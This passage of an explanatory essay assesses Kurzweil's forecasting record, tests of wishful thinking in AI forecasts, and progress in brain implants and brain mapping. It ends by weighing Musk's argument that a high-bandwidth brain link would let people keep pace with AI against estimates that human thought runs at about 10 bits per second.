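Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that the Youtopia group was harsher, rating 57% of the predictions false or weakly false. Its members did not work blind or in random order, so their ratings are less reliable.

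Kurzweil attributes his low scores to critics who treat near misses as failures. For example, he predicted that a supercomputer would be capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kapor wins the bet, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right. That is a fair question for anyone who said the test was centuries away, but the four-year delay would still matter to an investor who needed the machine in 2029. Kurzweil himself says that inventions mostly fail because their timing is wrong.

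Lateness explains little of the gap, because Armstrong's volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Kurzweil also counted the 12 "essentially correct" predictions in his favour because he thought they were likely to come true in the next year or two, so his claimed record relied partly on new forecasts.

A second possible reason is that Armstrong split the predictions more finely. If several statements depend on one mistaken idea, counting them separately adds failures. But there were only 25 more statements than predictions. Even if all 25 extra statements were false, and Kurzweil was right about 127 of the others, he would have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

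Most of the gap must therefore come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, and his evidence included a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, partly because a processor with several cores could count as several computers. A reader in 1999 would not have expected pockets or processor cores to count as evidence. Armstrong had told his volunteers to judge as that reader would and ask whether a prediction would have helped them plan ahead, which is a stricter test than whether it looks impressive afterwards.

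Even a fair percentage would be hard to interpret. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50%, although the second is hardly a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless considered 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. They trusted Kurzweil's model of computing more than his judgement, because they took his scoring himself at 86% as evidence that he was not learning much from his mistakes.

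Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. About half of the volunteers' judgements were "false", and about 15% were "weakly false". Armstrong published the average for each prediction in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*. The statement with the best average was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The volunteers agreed completely on five statements, judging them all false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people, and were the 2019 predictions in which people and computers came closest together. Kurzweil had expected routine phone calls with three-dimensional images, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch covering the whole body.

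A commenter on Armstrong's first results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change but was much better at predicting software, a pattern the percentages don't show. Translation apps that people could use in ordinary conversation and glasses that caption speech sounded far-fetched in 1999, but both existed by about 2020. The pattern fits the split between AI and merger well, because AI is software, while putting robots into someone's capillaries takes new hardware and a great deal of biology.

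### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds, and found that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn 70. Maes never wrote up the talk and didn't keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

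The writer Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law in 2007, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. The law is also named after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime, which is a much weaker claim than what Maes reported. A 30-year-old who expects uploading in 20 years fits Kelly's law but not Maes's pattern, in which the technology arrives just in time to save the predictor from death.

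Kelly collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and half of them placed it within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. The sample is small, the assumption is generous, and a result of half is weak evidence for a general rule. Kelly also offered an innocent explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their death and so tend to describe one they could live to see.

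AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the stronger version on a larger set of predictions of human-level AI. If people place AI near the end of their own lives, a 60-year-old should expect it sooner than a 30-year-old, and there should be a strong negative correlation between age and predicted waiting time. The correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waiting times.

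In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had tried another method on an earlier version of the same data. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that death. About 20% would do so by chance if the gaps between predicted AI and expected death were spread evenly over 50 years.

These tests are evidence against wishful thinking in forecasts of AI, but they may not rule it out in forecasts of uploading. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from dying, and uploading might. The people Maes studied were predicting uploads, and nobody seems to have repeated her comparison with data that others can check. Wishful thinking therefore remains possible in the forecasts of uploading, which have done worst.

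Kurzweil now fits her pattern. He was 77 in October 2025 and would be 84 in 2032, when he expects medicine to start outpacing ageing. But his original date was 2011, when he was 63 and could expect to live for many more years. The date moved towards the end of his life because the earlier predictions failed, so his case is weak evidence that he chose it to suit his age.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

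Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 257 predictions they collected from 1950 onwards, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. About 36% of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and 15 older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This suggests that many people choose a date near enough to be interesting but far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong.

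Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable answers, so nobody was an expert on when AI would arrive. This was a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts found that the data had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how people had arrived at their dates, and the entry "expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had evidently counted the 62 predictions with this entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks were in both groups because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Both authors accepted the correction.

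AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation and found that 54% of researchers working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, as did 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. Half of the "everyone else" group put it more than 75 years away. The samples are tiny, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of it, so these figures don't show that the AGI researchers knew better. But a prediction of 10 to 25 years made in 2010 meant a date between 2020 and 2035, which now looks far more sensible than 2085 or later.

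The joke therefore described forecasters accurately, but it was misleading about AI. If people in every decade say it is 20 years away, most of them will be wrong, and those who say so 20 years before it arrives will be right even though their reasons are just as poor.

### How have the sceptics done?

Predicting that little will happen makes it easier to score well, but such a record stops being useful when something major does happen. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make bad ones.

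In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research was about to stall, and Armstrong and colleagues rate him as remarkably prescient. He saw, for instance, how much trouble programs would have with ambiguous language, when specialists in the field were far too optimistic. He was right about the programs of 1965, but he was wrong about digital computers themselves. He suspected that they were close to the limit of what they could do, and he saw nothing that anyone could do directly towards building an intelligent machine.

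Theodore Modis made a similar mistake when he forecast that internet use would level off near 72%, using the same S-curves on which he based his case against the singularity. More than nine in ten people in rich countries are now online, and roughly three-quarters of people worldwide, both above his limit. An S-curve fitted before growth has finished can easily put the limit too low, which is a good reason to distrust his claim that computing had only a little room left to grow.

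Some sceptics have changed their minds. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been scathing about Kurzweil's and Moravec's books and thought human-level AI might be centuries away. In a 2023 interview he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity "in the dust". He dreaded this prospect, and gave no sign that he now expected people to merge with machines.

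The science journalist John Horgan has changed his views less. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American in 2010, he wondered whether Kurzweil believed his own predictions or was just using them to sell books and supplements. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) admits that ChatGPT surprised him. He says he now takes the singularity seriously, both because of ChatGPT and because the singularity's wealthy supporters have become close to Donald Trump. But he still considers it an escapist fantasy, arguing that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008 and that nobody has explained how brains make minds.

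Horgan's first reason is too strong. Drugs that release the immune system's brakes have been available to cancer patients since 2011, and have kept some people alive for years with melanomas that would once have killed them in months. But he is right that medicine has not sped up the way computing has, and the success of chatbots does not undermine his argument about brains and minds.

Few sceptics have given dates of their own, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has. In 2022 Musk said that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, and Marcus and others offered him a bet that eventually grew to half a million dollars. Musk had not answered when Fortune (2022) reported the offer. Marcus would lose if AI could do three of five things by the end of 2029: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain instructions, and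 turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems can already do a lot of the last two, though their code still has bugs. Marcus may well lose, but the result will be clear either way.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's best-known remark on the Singularity can't be checked in this way, because he gave no date and did not say what would change his mind. He wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and compared the idea to the domed cities and jetpack commuting imagined in his childhood, which never arrived. The remark has aged badly as a comment on AI, since there are now several reasons to believe in a singularity, whether or not they are sufficient. Jetpacks are a better comparison for human–machine merger. Engineers at Bell Aerosystems flew one in 1961, but it carried fuel for only about 20 seconds, and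 hardly anybody has ever needed one to commute.

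## How much merging has been achieved?

By late 2026 several dozen severely disabled people could control a computer, and in some cases speak, through electrodes in or near the brain. These devices have improved a great deal in three years, and one is now on sale in China. But they restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Uploading is much further off. Neuroscientists have mapped and roughly simulated the brain of a fruit fly, which has about one neuron for every 600,000 in a human brain.

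### Who has an implant?

The best-known user is Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake in 2016. For eight years he operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. As Ashlee Vance describes in LIFE magazine's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads, lined with electrodes, into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh could then move a cursor by intending to move it, and he went back to playing chess and video games. Within weeks most of the threads had slipped out of place, and only about 15% still worked. Neuralink rewrote the software to make better use of the working threads, and his control recovered.

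In November 2026, about 26 people were using Neuralink's implant, up from seven a year earlier, according to Forlini (2026) in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*. Synchron, its closest rival, had implanted its device in 15. Synchron's surgeons thread the device through a vein, so they don't have to open the skull, but the electrodes are further from the neurons and pick up a coarser signal.

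Both implants are still experimental. On 25 November Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which is meant to show whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. This permission does not allow the company to sell the implant. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had counted more than 30 participants so far. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible for the trial.

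Two other American companies are at earlier stages. Paradromics implanted its first long-term participant, a woman in her sixties with severely impaired speech, in June 2026. In September Paradromics (2026) announced that she had talked to her grandchildren on the phone through the device. The company quoted two of her sentences that the system had decoded perfectly, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often it makes errors. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that sits on the brain's surface. The FDA cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days of use, which is long enough for doctors to map a patient's brain but too short for a paralysed person who needs it every day.

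No brain implant that turns intentions into commands is on the American market yet. Forlini writes that no brain implants are, but surgeons have been fitting deep brain stimulators, which use electrical pulses to calm tremors, since the 1990s. Doctors in China can now prescribe an implant that decodes intentions, Neuracle's NEO. The country's regulator registered it on 13 March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) calls it the first implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) cleared for commercial prescription anywhere. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, and the decoded signals drive an external device that helps the patient's hand move. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that a second Chinese implant, from NeuroXess,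 has entered a fast-track review.

### How neural firing becomes a cursor movement or a sentence

Neurons signal to one another in brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close to a neuron picks these up as spikes in voltage. When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand to the right, some neurons in her motor cortex fire faster and others more slowly, even though the command never reaches the hand. To calibrate the system, she tries to follow a target on a screen while software records which pattern of firing goes with which direction. The simplest decoder then calculates

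v = W(r − r₀)

where r is the list of current firing rates, r₀ the rates at rest, W a table of weights learned during calibration, and v the cursor's velocity. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest and 30 times when she tries to move right, and its weight is 5 pixels per extra spike. The cursor then moves right at 50 pixels a second. Real systems combine hundreds of noisy electrodes and often replace the table of weights with a neural network. They also need regular recalibration, because the signals drift.

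For speech, surgeons put the electrodes in the brain area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes T15, a 45-year-old man with ALS who has 256 electrodes there. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely he is to be attempting each English speech sound. A language model then finds the most probable words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

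The language model matters because the mouth makes many sounds in nearly the same way. If the neural signals favour "I am gold" over "I am cold" by 55 to 45, but people say "I am cold" 20 times as often, the combined odds favour "cold" by 45 × 20 to 55, or about 16 to 1. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that a system for Mandarin got 61.5% of characters right from neural signals alone and 73.1% with a language model. Some of the fluency in these demonstrations therefore comes from statistics about what people usually say, which help less when a user wants to say something unusual.

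Most of these systems decode attempts to move, which is much narrower than reading thoughts. But in 2025 a team led from Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with about 74% of words correct at best. Paradromics reports finding distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant. In both cases, though, the person has already put the thought into words.

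### How well do the implants work?

T15 has used his implant more than almost anybody. Over nearly two years, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. His average speed was 56 words a minute. People type on a smartphone at about 36 words a minute and converse at about 160, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

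The study's most impressive figure, a word accuracy above 99%, comes from a test in which T15 used his voice to repeat sentences from a screen at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently was faster, and he found it less tiring, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. At home, 53% of his sentences came out exactly right the first time. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

These results are more consistent than they look. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors fall on words at random, 96.5% accuracy would make about 68% of such sentences perfect (0.965¹¹), and 53% perfect sentences would correspond to about 94% accuracy. So his everyday accuracy was probably a little lower than in the tests. This would be expected, because he was often tired, chose his own words, and used an older decoder for most of the study.

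Neuroprostheses can also let paralysed people type if they prefer. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked two paralysed people to attempt the finger movements they would make on an ordinary keyboard. The decoder worked well after as few as 30 practice sentences, and the faster participant reached 110 characters a minute. The other reached only 47 (Nature Asia, 2026), so a typical patient should not expect the best published speed.

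A third approach skips text and turns neural activity directly into sound, which lets users change their intonation as they speak. Its accuracy depends heavily on the test. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), listeners choosing from six sentences identified the right one 94% of the time, but those who had to write down what they heard got about 44% of the words wrong.

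| What the user attempts | Output | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking aloud (Card and colleagues) | Text | 31 words a minute | Over 99% of words |
| Mouthing words silently (Card and colleagues) | Text | 50 words a minute | 96.5% of words |
| Typing with both hands (Jude and colleagues) | Text | 22 words a minute | 98.4% of words |
| Speaking Mandarin (*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese*) | Text | 50 characters a minute | 73% of characters |
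| Speaking aloud or mouthing, with direct synthesis (*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*) | Voice | Almost no delay | About 56% of words understood |

Control of movement has improved too. T15 could steer a cursor at 2.9 bits per second, which is like picking correctly from seven or eight equally likely targets every second. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a paralysed man controlled three groups of virtual fingers, hitting 76 targets a minute, and used them to fly a simulated quadcopter through an obstacle course.

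Implants also last longer than sceptics might have expected. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, followed 14 people over a 20-year research programme and found that most of the electrode arrays kept working, in one case for 7.3 years. Some implants are inconvenient to use, however. T15's electrodes connect by a cable through his skin to a trolley of computers, which his carers need about 20 minutes to set up each day. Neuralink's and Paradromics' devices are wireless.

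### Reading, writing, restoring and adding

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that speech implants "remain one-directional". They read from the brain but don't stimulate neurons to give the user feedback. Devices that write to the nervous system are older and far more common. Over a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve so that deaf people can hear.

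A few experimental systems both read from the brain and write to it. Keith Thomas broke his neck diving into a pool in 2020. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026) reports that a team at the Feinstein Institutes in New York gave him implants that carry signals past the injury, and that he can now feed himself, drink from a cup and feel his dog's fur. This is remarkable medicine, but a sensation of touch in part of the hand is about as much as anybody can currently write to a human brain. Nobody has written a sentence or a fact into one, or has a good idea of how to.

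Whether a device reads or writes is a separate matter from whether it restores a function or adds one:

| | Restores a lost function | Adds a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from the brain | Speech, typing, cursor control, hand movement | Nothing yet that a healthy body can't do better |
| Writes to the brain or nerves | Hearing, touch, freedom from tremor | A sense of infrared light, in rats |

In 2013, a group at Duke University connected infrared detectors to the part of rats' brains that handles touch. Within about a month, the rats had learned to follow the invisible light to a reward. So a healthy adult brain can learn to use a new kind of input, which is one of the things Kurzweil's plan needs, but a new sense is still a long way from a new level of abstract thought. Flying the quadcopter was not a new human ability, since other people already fly them with handheld controllers.

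No trial of an implant has raised a healthy person's mental ability. None of the BCI trials described here set out to, since their participants all had serious disabilities. The implant gave T15 a way to express sentences he could already think of. The closest result is probably from a 2018 study of epilepsy patients who already had temporary electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. Researchers stimulated the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity during successful recall. Scores on a memory test rose by about 35%, but the study had only a handful of patients, and epilepsy often damages memory.

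The answer is less clear for technology that isn't implanted. In 2022 researchers at Boston University passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of healthy older adults for 20 minutes a day on four days. The participants remembered a few more words from a list, and the effect lasted at least a month. The treatment improved healthy people's memory, but it was hardly a merger, because no machine stored or recalled any of the words.

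### Can anyone avoid the surgery?

Few healthy people will accept brain surgery for a modest benefit, so companies that hope to sell to everyone are looking for ways to reach the brain without surgery. Kurzweil joined one of them, Subsense, as an adviser in September 2026. At the announcement he said that "ultimately we want to merge" the smartphone with the brain.

Subsense wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons or detect their activity. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is still experimenting with the separate parts of the technology, partly in mice. The cap shown at the launch was a non-working mock-up.

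The plan resembles Kurzweil's nanobots, but the particles are much simpler. They would not compute anything or find their own way through the capillaries. Kurzweil expects brains to connect to the cloud in the 2030s, which leaves little room for delay even on the optimistic assumption that Subsense, which he advises, moves as fast as Neuralink. Neuralink took ten years from its founding in 2016 to reach a pivotal trial, with far more money and a kind of electrode that researchers had already studied for decades. At that pace, Subsense, which is four years old, would begin its own pivotal trial in about 2032, and it plans to offer medical uses before a consumer product.

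Altman's start-up, Merge Labs, has nearly ten times as much money, but at its launch it had a research programme and no product. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry the information by ultrasound, so that no device has to sit in the brain tissue. Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain and cover a lot of it at once, but its best-established form detects changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity by a second or more. This signal may be enough to tell which of several movements a person is planning, but it is too slow to distinguish the individual sounds of speech. Engineered molecules might report neural activity more directly, but the company would then have to deliver them safely to a healthy brain.

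### How close is uploading?

Uploading a person would start with a map of their brain. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the AI's mistakes.

The largest complete map of an adult brain is of a fruit fly's. An international consortium published it in October 2024, and it covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 another consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 84,000 neurons and half a billion connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so others can compare the wiring with what the cells did.

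| Brain or part of one | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), mapped in 1986 | 302 | 285 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, mapped in 2025 | 84,000 | 1 million |
| Fruit fly, mapped in 2024 | 139,000 | 620,000 |
| Whole mouse brain, not yet mapped | about 70 million | 1,200 |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 1 |

Cost is the main obstacle to larger maps. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Bringing that under a billion dollars would require cutting the cost by another factor of about 10,000. This is conceivable because AI is good at the sort of work involved in tracing neurons and correcting the traces,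 and this is one part of the merger that faster AI could speed up directly. Storing the images would also be a problem. The cubic millimetre of mouse brain took up about 1,600 terabytes, so a human brain, at roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would need about two billion terabytes.

Emulating a brain also requires more than a map of it. The same report treats mapping as one of three problems, along with recording what neurons do and building models that behave as they do. For example, scientists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons, for 40 years, but nobody has yet produced a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

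A wiring diagram leaves out most of what changes from moment to moment. It shows which neurons touch and how big the contacts are, but it doesn't directly measure how strongly one neuron affects the next. It doesn't show the chemicals that spread through brain tissue and change how whole groups of cells respond, such as when an animal is hungry or frightened. It usually misses the electrical junctions between neurons. Because it records the brain at a single moment, it also doesn't show the rules by which experience changes the connections. Without those rules, an upload might start with someone's memories but be unable to form new ones.

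Modellers fill these gaps with assumptions. In 2024 researchers turned the fly map into a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly identified neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts. The success of such a crude model is surprising, and it is good evidence that wiring alone explains a fair amount of simple behaviour.

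In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly's body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Supporters presented it as an uploaded animal, but the brain map does not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs. The engineers instead linked selected output neurons to movement controllers that other researchers had built. The brain model helped determine when the fly walked, but the controllers supplied much of the skill of walking. Nobody tested whether the simulation had kept anything the original fly had learned, as an upload should.

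### Is this the first stage of a merger, or medicine?

Vance calls Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and describes his implant as the start of a new era, in which he would have AI fused into his brain. Forlini reports that industry insiders expect the first approved device to begin a decades-long process of merging minds with machines. Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, imagines an implant that could tell what a hungry person wants to eat and perhaps order it.

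The historian Mike Jay, interviewed in Nautilus' *Our Messy Cyborg Past and Future* (2026), says Neuralink makes very sophisticated medical technology for what is probably a small number of severely disabled people. In his view, Musk's sales pitch, in which everyone becomes superintelligent and uploads their consciousness, combines that technology with ideas from the cyberpunk fiction of the 1980s and 1990s.

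Jay's description fits the evidence better. Arbaugh has a new way of operating a computer, which has changed his life, but any AI he uses runs on that computer or in a data centre, as it does for someone who types.

Still, a technology's medical origins are a poor guide to its later uses. Modern plastic surgery owes much to the treatment of soldiers' wounds in the First World War, and many of today's patients are healthy. Implants could follow the same path. T15's case makes this more plausible, because his accuracy rose when the researchers gave him a better decoder without replacing or moving the electrodes. Progress in AI can therefore improve an implant without another operation, at least until the decoder extracts all the information the electrodes collect.

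Cochlear implants are a less encouraging precedent. Surgeons have been fitting them for decades and they work, but people with normal hearing don't ask for one because a healthy ear is better. Speech implants also fall short of healthy function. T15's 56 words a minute transformed his life, but that is about a third of the normal speaking rate.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, offer a more detailed version of the optimistic view. Several of them, including both lead authors, work for a company called Uploading Inc. Their survey sets out five levels: commands, language, meaning, "scenarios" and a two-way exchange of thoughts. Today's implants handle commands and, increasingly, language. The levels are not equal steps, so this progress does not put the field two-fifths of the way to the last one. Commands and speech both pass through the motor cortex, and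 decoding them better does little to show researchers which signals an exchange of thoughts would need.

The first trial in healthy volunteers will reveal more about the prospects for a merger than another hundred patients would, because the volunteers will compare the implant with their own hands and voices. Arbaugh compares using his with using a stick held in his mouth.

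## Would a brain link let people keep pace with AI?

A faster link between brain and computer would probably not let people keep pace with AI. Human thought and action seem to run at only about 10 bits per second, so most of the extra capacity would go unused. When an AI is better than people at a task, working together also tends to produce worse results than the AI's alone. A device that did some of the thinking itself might avoid both problems, but it would be hard to say whether the person or the device was keeping up.

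### Musk's argument

Elon Musk gave the best-known version of the argument in 2017, when he spoke to Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Unless people joined with AI, he warned, it would leave them behind, and they would be "effectively useless, or like a pet", as CNNMoney (2017) quoted him. The reasoning has three premises:

1. AI will surpass people at intellectual work.
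2. People cannot work at AI's level because the channel between brain and computer is too slow.
3. People with a fast enough channel would still have something useful to contribute.

Musk concludes that a high-bandwidth implant would keep people relevant. The AI results of 2026 make the first premise easy to grant, so the argument depends on the claims about bandwidth and relevance.

Musk still makes this case. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that people communicate at 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange trillions, so even a friendly AI would find talking to us like talking to trees. He added that faster communication would improve alignment, the match between what AI does and what people want. *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), from the technology site 快科技, reports that he also admitted present devices are nowhere near the speeds he has in mind.

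By these figures, computers communicate at least ten billion times as fast as people. Even if an implant made people a thousand times faster, computers would still be at least ten million times as fast. Musk therefore has to argue that a link could make people fast enough to be useful, even though they would remain far slower than machines.

### Ten bits per second

The main evidence against the bandwidth premise comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, in which the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it. The rates are in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure a person's rate, they asked how many different actions the person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as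 how hard a typist hits a key.

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, each keystroke might seem to convey log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. But English is highly predictable (a "q" is nearly always followed by a "u"), and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character conveys only about one bit. So the typist's rate is

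2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

To check whether slow fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, then solved it in just over seven seconds. He did not take in the cube much faster than he solved it, which suggests that slow hands are not the main limit.

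| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

"About 10" is therefore a rough figure. Some of the spread comes from differences in method. Zheng and Meister estimate that a talk at 160 words a minute carries only 13 bits per second, because they assume that listeners use plenty of context to predict what comes next. The figure of 39 for speech comes from a study that predicted each syllable only from the one before it, which makes speech look less predictable. But even the highest figure in the table is half of Musk's 100.

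The senses take in information vastly faster than the brain uses it. A colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain uses roughly one bit in every hundred million to decide what to do.

### Why a faster cable may not help

A 120-word message contains about 600 bits, so writing it at 10 bits per second takes a minute. If you can't think of the words any faster than that, a brain link that carries a trillion bits per second will send each word as soon as you think of it, but the whole message will still take a minute.

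People also seem to pursue only one line of thought at a time. When two tasks compete for their attention, they have to deal with one before starting the other, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. Zheng and Meister think we overlook this limit because we could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it feel as if we could do them all at once. They call this the "Musk illusion" and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second. They suggest that he could just use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in the research, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get round the limit.

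An implant can still help someone who can't communicate as fast as they can think. Measured on the same scale as the typist, T15, the man with ALS, produces just under 5 bits per second through his speech implant, so he could gain a lot from a better device, much more than a healthy person could.

The same limit applies to information coming from the AI. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*), so a 100,000-word report takes about seven hours to read. An AI could send the whole report to an implant in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to make a brain understand it any faster.

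### Replies to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). He and a colleague have since made the objection in a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar cite. The objection matters for anyone who wants to control a robot body by thought, but it gives little support to Musk's argument, which is about exchanging ideas with AI. Sauerbrei called the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

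Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second but still wants high-capacity implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Similarly, a device may have to record a huge amount of neural activity to work out one simple intention.

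Angle also argues that people want to do more with a body than issue commands. Zheng and Meister had pointed out that most paralysed people can speak, and could direct a robot with a few words, such as "Siri: sip beer". Angle replied that not everyone wants a beer poured into their mouth. He calculates that even a crude description of posture, with 14 groups of joints in ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. Both points are reasonable, though Angle sells this technology or hopes to. He jokes that if the estimate is right, our thinking may be the part of us that most needs replacing, but his points support implants that restore movement and sensation, and give no reason to think that an implant would speed up anyone's reasoning.

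*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a possibility that would help Musk more, which is that an implant might one day tap a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The measurements cannot rule this out because they all come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang doubts that such a stream could be many times faster. Brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ enormously in size, possibly because every brain has to keep time with muscles that work at much the same speed. This evidence is only suggestive, since brain rhythms don't show how much information a brain could express.

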